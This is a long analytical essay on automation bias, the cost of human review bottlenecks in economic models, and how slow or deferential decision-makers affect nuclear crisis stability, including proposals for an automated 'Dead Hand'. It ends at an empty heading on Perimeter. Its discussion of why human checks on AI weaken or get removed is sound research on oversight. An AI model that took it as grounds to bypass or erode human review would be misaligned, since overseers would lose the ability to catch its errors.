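# Automation Bias and the Human Bottleneck: When Keeping People in AI Decisions Harms Crisis Stability or Economic Efficiency

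## Why people are kept in AI decisions, and two ways it can go wrong

Laws, companies and armed forces often require a person to check what an AI system recommends before anyone acts on it. The person is expected to notice when the system is wrong, but this check can fail in two opposite ways. The person may defer to the system and approve its mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Or the person may take so long over each case that the delay does more harm than the check prevents. This is the human bottleneck, in which the number and speed of reviewers limit a process that machines could run faster.

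An analyst at an air-defence post might have ten seconds to accept or reject a program's label of an approaching aircraft as hostile. Such a program is called a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers information or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. Acting against its recommendation is called an override. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a survey version of the analyst's task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with the help of an algorithm or a human adviser.

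### In, on and out of the loop

How much the analyst matters depends on what happens if the analyst does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system can't fire a missile until the analyst approves. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself unless the analyst, who is watching it, intervenes. With the human out of the loop, the system fires without anyone approving or supervising that particular shot.

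Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They tell the two apart by asking whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. By that test, a mandatory signature puts the signer in the loop, however routine the signing has become. The two arrangements are adjacent levels on an influential scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. Inattention therefore has opposite effects at the two levels, because an analyst who has looked away delays a shot at level 5 and lets it go ahead at level 6.

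One machine can combine all three. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. If the driver had adjusted the brake's sensitivity beforehand, they would still count the driver as on the loop during emergency braking, in an "anticipatory" role. Under the plainer usage, which is based only on the individual action, that driver is out of the loop.

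### What the person is for

The most obvious reason to keep a human reviewer is that a person may catch the machine's mistakes, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did with a false missile warning in 1983. The reviewer may also have information the machine lacks, for instance that an airliner took off late. A person is needed to answer for the result and to stop the system when it fails in a way its designers did not foresee. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, gives two more reasons. Designers leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, and the public will not accept a high-risk system with no human in it.

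A reviewer's signature is enough to give an organisation somebody to hold responsible, but catching an error takes time, skill and an independent look. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Whether that catches bugs depends on how closely the senior engineer reads the changes. The column also cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails.

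Two people with the same formal power can differ in how independently of the machine they see the evidence. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who reads the scan and the patient's history alongside the machine's flags, with a surgeon who sees the organs through a computer-generated overlay. The surgeon's judgment could not take the same form without the machine. An analyst who sees a red symbol on a screen, but never the radar track behind it, is closer to the surgeon's position and can hardly provide a second opinion.

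### How deference sets in

Most operators have other work besides monitoring automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and finds that people monitor automation too little when manual tasks compete with it for their attention.

People also have less reason to check a reliable program, because checking takes effort and seldom finds an error. If the program is right 99 times in 100, an analyst who verifies every label will find nothing wrong in 99 checks out of 100. Skipping a check saves time immediately, while the harm from a missed error is rare and may fall on somebody else. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This does not make accurate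 machines worse overall, since they also give people fewer errors to miss, but it does mean that a reviewer's usefulness changes as the machine improves.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. One classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

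Meanwhile, the skill needed to overrule the machine fades. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than average. She called the monitoring job "very boring but very responsible" and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

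Bainbridge based her argument on control rooms and earlier psychology, and recent authors apply her reasoning to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes knowledge workers moving from producing text or analysis to verifying it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experts also over-rely on AI, especially just outside their own field, as an experienced programmer may when an AI agent writes code in a language new to them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention. An employer could not detect this inattention by counting approvals.

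### Automation bias and its neighbours

The term "automation bias" came from aviation research in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a mental shortcut that replaces careful checking. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the analyst overlooks an incoming aircraft because the program gave no alert. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from the machine, as when the program labels an airliner hostile and the analyst approves, although the aircraft's radio signal identifies it as civilian.

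Neither error shows that the aid isn't worth using. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which students with an automated aid performed better overall than students without one, but missed more of the events that the aid did not flag. Automation bias therefore means relying on the machine more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence, rather than just relying on it heavily.

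In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called this overreliance misuse and contrasted it with disuse, the neglect of automation that would help. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, and an alarm catches every hostile aircraft but also goes off for 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 aircraft, it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator soon learns to ignore the alarm, even when it is right. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note that research has found both misuse and disuse to be common among human operators.

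A more recent term, algorithm aversion, describes people's rejection of machine advice that is better than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues argue that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but that a person without the bias is not necessarily averse. Such a person may just rely on the tool as much as is justified.

Complacency, which means monitoring too little, is harder to separate from automation bias. A complacent analyst may go years without an error if the machine makes none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tie automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Omission errors would then no longer count as automation bias, as they did for Mosier and Skitka. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately, and combined them in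 one model based on attention. The broader definition, which includes omission errors, is more useful for judging a review arrangement because the human check has failed in either case. The remedy still depends on why it failed. Extra time should help someone who never looked at the contrary evidence, but may do little for someone who saw it and trusted the machine anyway. Skitka designed scenario studies to find out which of these happens when people follow wrong advice.

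Sometimes it is better for people not to intervene at all. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely than leaving the flight computer alone. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this case to show that a person can remain responsible without direct control. The pilot is justified in relying on the computer because it has proved reliable at that particular task.

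Researchers can put a number on reliance. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If an analyst first estimates a 40% chance that an aircraft is hostile, then sees the program's estimate of 90% and settles on 65%, the analyst has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the program, and a weight of 1 would mean adopting its estimate. A weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable when the advice is independent and well intentioned, but advice from a machine far more accurate than the analyst deserves more weight, so a high weight does not prove bias. A stricter way to measure bias is to count only cases where a person had the right answer and changed it because of wrong advice.

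### More time or less deference

Bainbridge also describes the bottleneck in her paper. A computer that follows fully specified rules decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. If an operator must follow the details of those decisions, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. Operators also need time to prepare before they can make good judgments. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

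Suppose the air-defence program sends 360 labels an hour to a single analyst, which leaves ten seconds for each. If a proper check takes a minute, the analyst clears 60, and 300 are waiting at the end of the first hour. Six analysts could keep up, at six times the wage bill. With only one, either the queue grows or the checks become shallower. More time for review therefore reduces deference but adds delay. This trade-off gets worse as machines get faster. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting aid, to give senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

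The evidence linking time pressure to deference is decent but mixed. When Rosbach and colleagues put 28 trained pathology experts under time limits, wrong AI advice overturned correct judgments no more often than before, but the experts relied on the AI more and the resulting errors were larger. Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance. A longer deadline gives reviewers the opportunity to check more closely, but the vigilance experiments show that they may not take it.

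There is some room to improve review without slowing it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and it is possible to intervene in each. Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for how they used an aid verified it more and made fewer errors, though the comparison relies on participants' own reports of how they felt. Another option is selective automation, in which the machine decides the cases it is confident about and people review the rest, with more time for each. However, no person sees the cases where the machine is confident but wrong.

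The harm from a minute's delay depends on the setting. Economic efficiency means getting the most value from a process after subtracting the cost of errors, reviewers' time and waiting. A reviewer improves it when preventing errors saves more than the wages and delay cost. Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to strike first. It is easier to maintain when both sides have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It is harder under launch on warning, a policy of launching missiles when sensors indicate an attack but before any weapon has landed, because the whole decision must be made within minutes. Slow review can then prevent a launch in response to a false alarm by giving people time to discover the error. It can also do harm if a government doubts its people can respond in time and so decides to strike early or hand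 the decision to machines.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show which assumptions make a reviewer worth having, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments are better at isolating causes, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In Skitka's study, the gauges were always accurate and the participants knew it, so anyone who followed the aid against the gauges had made an error. But this control makes experiments less realistic. Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who took a median of 12 minutes and earned a little course credit, with no lives at stake.

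Workplace and court records cover professionals working under real pressure, but often contain little more than how frequently people agreed with the machine. A 98% approval rate could reflect an excellent machine or an inattentive reviewer, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing which recommendations were wrong. In financial markets and cyber defence, machines already act before people can, so the consequences of having no timely reviewer are visible there. Accident reports can describe a failure in detail but not how often such failures happen, because investigators rarely study the cases where the reviewer was right.

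There are few real nuclear crises to study, so researchers use wargames, though the players know that no lives are at stake. Laws and military policies establish what a reviewer must do, but other kinds of evidence are needed to judge whether anyone could do it in ten seconds.

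## Economic models of when a human reviewer is worth the cost

A reviewer takes some errors out of a machine's output and puts some new ones in. Suppose, as an illustration, that the machine errs in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share f of the machine's correct decisions. Without review the error rate is e. With review it becomes

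e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the machine errors that the reviewer misses, and the second covers the errors that the reviewer adds. If every error does the same harm, review reduces errors only when

c/f > (1 − e)/e

If a machine errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer reduces total errors only by being more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of the errors and leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone. Out of 1,000 cases, the machine gets 50 wrong. The reviewer fixes 20 of those but spoils 28 or 29 of the 950 that were right, so total errors rise from 5% to 5.85%. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, the ratio has to exceed 99, and a reviewer who still catches 40% of the errors must spoil fewer than about 4 in every 1,000 correct decisions.

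An employer would see this reviewer override the machine 48 or 49 times in the first 1,000 cases. That looks like diligent oversight, although more than half of the overrides are mistakes.

A reviewer's value depends heavily on which cases they see. Suppose the machine can pick out 100 doubtful cases that contain 30 of its 50 errors. Within that group it errs 30% of the time, so the required ratio drops to about 2.3. The same reviewer, whose ratio is about 13, now reduces total errors to about 4%. This is the argument for selective automation. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a way to design such policies without a full theory of how people decide.

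### Unequal harms and the price of waiting

Errors seldom do equal harm. Let M be the cost of missing a machine error and N the cost of overturning a correct decision. Let W be the reviewer's wage per case and D the cost of the delay. Review is then worth having when

ecM − (1 − e)fN > W + D

By this measure, the reviewer who raised the error rate to 5.85% may still be worth paying for. If a missed error is a fraud that costs $10,000 and a wrong override annoys a customer at a cost of $500, the reviewer saves an average of $200 per case by catching errors and loses about $14 through wrong overrides. That leaves about $186 per case to cover wages and delay. In air defence, a reviewer can do more harm than good, because overturning a correct "civilian" label may lead to an airliner being shot down.

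The delay depends on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose that cases arrive at random and that one reviewer handles 10 an hour on average, some quickly and some slowly. In the simplest queueing model,

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

At 8 arrivals an hour, a case takes half an hour, including about six minutes of review. At 9.5 it takes two hours. At 10 the backlog grows without limit, even though capacity seems to match demand, because the reviewer can't save idle minutes for later. If an hour's delay costs $100 and the wage comes to about $12 a case, the same fraud reviewer, working with the same skill, produces a net gain of about $124 a case at 8 arrivals an hour and a net loss of about $26 at 9.5.

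Hiring a second reviewer and splitting the cases would cut the average time at 9.5 arrivals to about 11 minutes, and review would again be worth its cost. A queue is therefore a weak reason to abolish review when an employer can find more reviewers, but a stronger one when only a few people have the necessary skill or authority.

Errors that slip through review and come back later make queues worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, count the human time on an AI-assisted task as the check itself plus any later hours of repair. Their formula for the average wait before anyone starts on a task is

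average wait = u/(1 − u) × (1 + v)/2 × average handling time

Here u is the share of the team's time that the work fills, and v measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Suppose a team does 8 tasks an hour by hand, at exactly six minutes each. The average wait is 12 minutes. If an AI drafts everything, each check takes two minutes, but one draft in 20 also needs an hour of repairs. Average handling time falls to five minutes, yet the average wait rises to 39 because each long repair holds up everything behind it. A manager who tracked only handling time would see an improvement. At 9.9 tasks an hour, the AI instead cuts the wait from nearly five hours to about an hour and a half, because a team near overload benefits greatly from any saving in average time.

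Bartolucci and Vivo also show that as the queue grows, a rational reviewer lets more low- and medium-risk drafts through unread and spends less time on the risky ones, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Workload alone can therefore cause shallow checking, even if the reviewer is neither lazy nor too trusting of the machine. AI relieves an overloaded team only if enough tasks go through it and checking plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the work by hand. In the example, if one draft in ten came back instead of one in 20, each task would take eight minutes of human time instead of six.

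Another response is to protect reviewers' time and accept that they will review a smaller share of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on review time, such as 100 hours a week for an institution's examiners, with cases routed to them automatically. The cap prevents overload, but if demand keeps growing, the share of cases they review shrinks towards zero. If demand started at 100 hours a week and doubled every year, the examiners could review only about 3% of it after five years. Estimating how often demand outgrows review time in practice would require records of real review backlogs.

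### Review as the slowest step

Adding reviewers can get more cases through, but it may not make any single job faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of which are review. If a machine does the other eight hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the machine does that work instantly, the job still takes two hours, so it can be at most five times faster unless review also gets shorter. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

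This calculation leaves out what people do with the time they save. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study jobs in which the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step lowers the quality of the whole job. The name comes from an economic model by Michael Kremer, which was named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a worker splits a day evenly between two steps, and the quality of each step equals the share of the day spent on it. The quality of the job is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over the first step, the worker can spend the whole day on the second. Even if the machine's quality is only 0.4, below the worker's 0.5, the quality of the job rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

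Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who is freed from routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses. By the same logic, people who stop drafting and only review could become better reviewers, which would make their work more valuable. That holds only if the employer does not fill the free time with more cases. Gans notes that cheaper and better services may attract more customers, so the time saved could easily go to handling additional cases.

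Automating one step also changes the gain from automating the next. Firms may therefore adopt several tools at once and remove a human check along with the steps around it. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result for work done in a fixed sequence. The cheapest arrangement may give the AI an unbroken chain of steps, including some that a person would do better. They also find that, in practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. A human check in the middle of a sequence breaks the chain, so firms have a reason to drop the check even if the reviewer is good.

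### When a better machine gets less out of the reviewer

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on effort, and effort has a cost. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a rational person who trusts the machine accepts its advice when

machine's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort cost ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

Suppose a reviewer earns $1 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one, and working out the answer takes effort worth 20 cents. A reviewer who would be right 90% of the time will accept the answer of any machine that is right at least 80% of the time. The employer gets a worse decision, though the reviewer has acted rationally. Raising the stakes or making the check easier would move the 80% threshold closer to 90%.

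Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask who should have the final say when effort responds to the machine in this way. In their model, an employer wants to pick the best project, which an AI identifies with probability E. An employee who works harder is also more likely to learn what the projects are worth. But the employee may favour a different project, worth only a fraction α of the best one to the employer. The employer first gives the final decision to the AI or the employee, and the employee then decides how hard to work.

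If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. A better AI therefore gives the employee less reason to make an effort. Giving the employee the final say usually raises effort, because the employee can then choose an option they prefer over the AI's suggestion. Effort still falls as the AI improves, because the employee has a better suggestion to fall back on.

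In the simplest version, the employee's effort under AI authority equals 1 − E, and the employer receives this fraction of the best possible payoff:

E + α(1 − E)²

When α = 0.8, the employer gets 0.80 without AI. An AI that succeeds 10% of the time lowers this to about 0.75, and one that succeeds 37.5% of the time lowers it to about 0.69. The employee and the AI together do better than the employee alone only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. An employer who can't get an AI that reliable would do better with a less capable one or none.

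Athey and colleagues describe four kinds of AI that an employer might choose. If the technology is good enough, the AI should make the decisions and eventually replace the employee. If it is weaker, and the employee's effort depends little on the AI's quality, the employee should decide and every improvement to the AI helps. If effort depends strongly on the AI's quality, the employer may deliberately keep the AI less reliable than it could be. The fourth kind is an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends choices the employee dislikes so that the employee works harder to avoid them.

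The size of the loss in the worked example comes from the extreme assumption that an employee without an AI works hard enough to learn everything. When the employee's effort responds less to the AI, a better AI improves the joint result. The AI in the basic model either finds the best project or finds nothing, so the employee never has to catch a wrong answer that the AI presents confidently. The model is therefore a better account of why people stop looking for information than of why they approve wrong answers.

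Employers can use pay to restore reviewers' effort, but this becomes expensive as machines improve. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and always finds any error. The employer pays a bonus for each correct final answer. If the machine errs in 5% of cases, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make the check worthwhile. At a 1% error rate it must be at least $100, and the employer pays it on nearly every case, mostly for answers the machine already got right. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final answers avoids this problem. More elaborate rules may slow the growth in pay as machine errors become rarer, but they can't stop it.

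Their solution is to plant some cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and the employer knows the right one, and to pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The reward for effort then depends on the share of planted cases and the size of the bonus, however rare natural errors become. This seems better than buying a worse machine, because the employer can correct the planted errors afterwards and keep using the good machine for all other cases. But reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from natural ones. Yin and colleagues also assume that reviewers never overturn a correct answer, which sets f at zero. A reviewer who expects planted errors may become too suspicious and overturn correct answers. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, overturning even 0.5% of its correct answers would add more errors than catching 40% of its mistakes would remove.

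Another solution is to make the AI's weaknesses easy to recognise. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Even then, reviewers may respond very differently to the same system. In a model by Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), tiny differences in how well workers can check AI output lead to sharp differences in whether they delegate and how much they verify.

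### The gap between doing and checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the reviewer's problem to a whole economy. Their model compares two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Feedback delay is the time until anyone can tell whether the work was good. It is milliseconds for a coding error that a compiler detects and years for a venture capital investment. A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a worker's wage, and can afford to verify it if the check costs less than some budget. This gives four kinds of task:

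| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As computing power grows, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate approaches 100%. The share that people can afford to verify depends on experience, which grows slowly. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the two shares the measurability gap. They point out that the first popular AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks are harder to check, and more of them fall into the runaway risk zone.

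The model also includes reasons why human checking could get worse. People gain experience by doing routine work, so automating that work removes the training of future reviewers, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators. In the simplified model, experience settles at the time spent on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which skill fades. If routine work fell from 60% to 10% of people's time and practice stayed at 10%, experience would fall by about 71%, and at a constant wage each check would cost three and a half times as much. Current experts also help to automate their own jobs, because their corrections become training data. Hiring more experienced reviewers may not help, because if pay rises faster than skill, they work faster but cost more per check.

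Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to deploy AI they can't check. A firm keeps the savings from automation, while customers and the public bear part of the harm when it fails. Firms also have less reason to check because competitors can use the tools and knowledge that checking produces. A firm spends less on verification when it pays for a smaller share of the harm, and nothing when it pays for none. Output then rises while hidden faults accumulate. Catalini and colleagues propose remedies that include strict liability, simulated practice for trainees and tools that make an AI's behaviour easier to inspect.

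### Does checking have to stay human?

The predicted drift depends on the assumption that verification can't speed up the way other work does. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns a requirement into an automatic test. Whatever they still count as verification is therefore human work, and how much of it will be left is an open question. They acknowledge that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce or understand. A proof-checking program can confirm a proof that no person has read, although somebody still has to make sure that the theorem it proves is the right one.

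Catalini and colleagues' cost formula may also exaggerate the cost of slow feedback. It multiplies an expert's wage by the whole delay, even though the expert can do other work during the years an investment takes to mature. They justify this by saying that the expert remains liable throughout. But an insurer can spread that liability over many cases, and Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to start selling insured results.

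The model's most important assumption is that there is a large penalty for correlated errors when one AI checks another. The cost of these checks falls towards zero in the model as computing power grows, which would close the measurability gap. Catalini and colleagues add the penalty because the two AIs may share blind spots, but they assume its size rather than estimating it. Suppose one AI errs in 1% of cases. A second AI that misses a tenth of those errors lowers the rate to 0.1%, while one that shares most of the first one's blind spots and misses nine-tenths lowers it only to 0.9%. Whether human review remains a bottleneck depends largely on how many of the first AI's errors the second one misses, which can't be determined from the model.

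The argument about incentives is stronger. A firm that pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes has too little reason to check its work, whether a person or a program does the checking.

Growth economists disagree about the same assumption. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti simulate an economy with "weak links", which are essential tasks that hold back everything else. According to pushandutt's summary in *How to AI?*, income per person may stay only modestly above its trend for a long time even if AI makes most tasks extremely productive, because output still depends on the shrinking set of tasks that need people. Catalini and colleagues call verification the ultimate weak link and argue that even 1% of essential human oversight would hold growth back. By the serial limit, though, a job that is 1% review can still become up to 100 times faster, so a permanent bottleneck still allows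 enormous growth.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects the bottlenecks to disappear. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He defines bottleneck work as work that has to expand, or else become endlessly valuable, for the economy to keep growing, and gives decision-making as one example. Leaving such work to a fixed number of people while everything else expands would be wasteful, so the economy automates all of it. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. People can still earn wages, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

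Restrepo models where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there, so human review could still hold back growth for decades in his model. He also assumes that what matters is whether the work gets done, but when a law requires a person's signature, no amount of computing power can supply it. If the work grew while the number of qualified signers stayed fixed, each signer would have to approve more cases per hour, and they would meet the requirement with less and less checking.

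## Theories of how slow or deferential decision-makers affect a crisis

A slow reviewer costs a business money, but in a confrontation between nuclear-armed states, the harm from a slow decision also depends on what each side expects the other to do. The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first edition 1960). He imagined an armed householder who finds an armed burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of the same fear.

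### When fear of an attack causes one

Schelling first gave each of two players a known chance of attacking without good reason, for instance by accident. He scored peace as 1, a successful surprise attack as 0.5, suffering one as −0.5 and a simultaneous attack as 0. With these scores, each player does best by waiting if the other's chance of an unprovoked attack is below 50%. If both chances are 20%, both players wait. If one player's chance is 60%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player foresees this and attacks too. Fear of the other's fear therefore either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain when both players act on these calculations.

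Fear can build up gradually between two rivals that rely on imperfect warning systems. A system may miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A side that grows more afraid of attack will rationally accept more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to accept more false alarms too.

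Both sides would be safer if they agreed to demand stronger evidence before acting. Schelling doubted that they could enforce such an agreement, because it would depend on how long people will wait to be sure, which an inspector can't see. Each side therefore benefits if the other side's reviewers are patient, but can't easily confirm that they are.

### A small model of slow review

The numbers in this model are only an illustration. Suppose that striking first costs a state F for certain, because its rival will retaliate with whatever survives. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes and S if one does. If p is the chance of being struck, waiting costs pS on average, so the state strikes when

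p > F/S

With F = 80 and S = 100, the state strikes only if it thinks the chance of being struck is above 0.8. Schelling's more general rule compares the loss from wrongly attacking, here 80, with the loss from wrongly waiting, here 20. The odds of being struck must therefore be better than 4 to 1, which is the same threshold.

Now suppose leaders take so long to approve retaliation that an attack might destroy their weapons first. Being struck becomes worse, and S rises to 160. The threshold falls to 0.5, so a state that sees a 60% chance of attack would now strike when it would previously have waited. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives it more reason to strike first.

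Automated retaliation brings S back to 100 and the threshold back to about 0.8, but the machine might start a war by accident. Let a be the chance that it does so during the crisis when no attack is coming, and suppose that an accidental war also costs 100. Automation then lowers the expected cost of waiting only if

60p > 100a(1 − p)

When the chance of being struck is 10%, the machine is worth having if its accident risk is below about 6.7%. That limit falls to about 0.6% when the chance is 1%, and to about 0.006% when it is one in 10,000. Automation therefore looks most attractive in a severe crisis, when a mistake would also be easiest to make. The accident risk also increases the rival's chance of being struck, which may push the rival over its threshold.

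Survivable weapons, like automation, can change the threshold. If a state's weapons can survive an attack, slow approval does not raise S. If S fell to 80, striking first would never be the better choice, however likely an attack seemed. Survivable weapons on the rival's side raise F, with the same result.

### The argument that human delay is dangerous

People who worry about human delay point to shrinking warning times. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) gives flight times to the United States of hours for Soviet bombers, about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and about 15 minutes for submarine-launched missiles. It quotes a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile might give only six minutes. Detection, assessment, the decision and the transmission of orders all have to fit into that time. At Mach 5, however, a missile covers only about 600 kilometres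 in six minutes, so the six-minute figure fits an attack on Washington from a nearby ship better than one on missile silos far inland.

The next premise is that command is vulnerable. Lowther and McGiffin expect an enemy to use hard-to-detect cruise missiles to attack the communications that link the president to the weapons. Only the president can authorise a US nuclear strike, so if the president could be killed within minutes, a slow decision might mean that no strike is authorised.

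Conventional war may also become too fast for deliberation. Armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than their opponents. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the fear that a country could lose a conventional war before its leaders had time to decide carefully about nuclear weapons. He notes, though, that war plans already account for rapid conventional defeat.

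A government with these fears may change its procedures long before a crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the set of essays that includes Horowitz's, lists launch on warning and pre-delegation among the likely responses. Pre-delegation means giving commanders advance authority to launch, and both procedures make it easier for a mistake to start a war.

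There is some precedent for both delegating launch authority in advance and launching on warning. US commanders held pre-delegated authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. But Podvig (2025) cautions in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Russia may have chosen this wording to keep attackers uncertain and may still prefer to wait rather than launch on warning.

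### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

Lowther and McGiffin considered three conventional responses to short warning times: weapons that can better survive a first strike, a policy of striking pre-emptively, and putting US missiles close enough to expose rivals to the same danger. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose the response the president had set in advance for that kind of attack, and order it. They acknowledged that AI fails often and that there are no past nuclear wars for it to learn from. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the idea within a month.

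Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, gave more detail. A newly elected president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and pick a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the closest match during an attack, and the president would still decide. In automatic mode, the system would carry out the response itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

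Planning ahead could improve the president's choice of response, because the president currently has less than ten minutes to decide and, according to Lowther and McGiffin, takes no part in the regular exercises. But a choice made in peacetime only determines what to do if an attack comes. The president would still need to know whether a particular alarm is real, which is the question that matters most for avoiding an accidental war. In manual mode the president could still ask that question, though a hurried and unpractised person is likely to defer to a ready-made answer.

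### How automatic was Perimeter?

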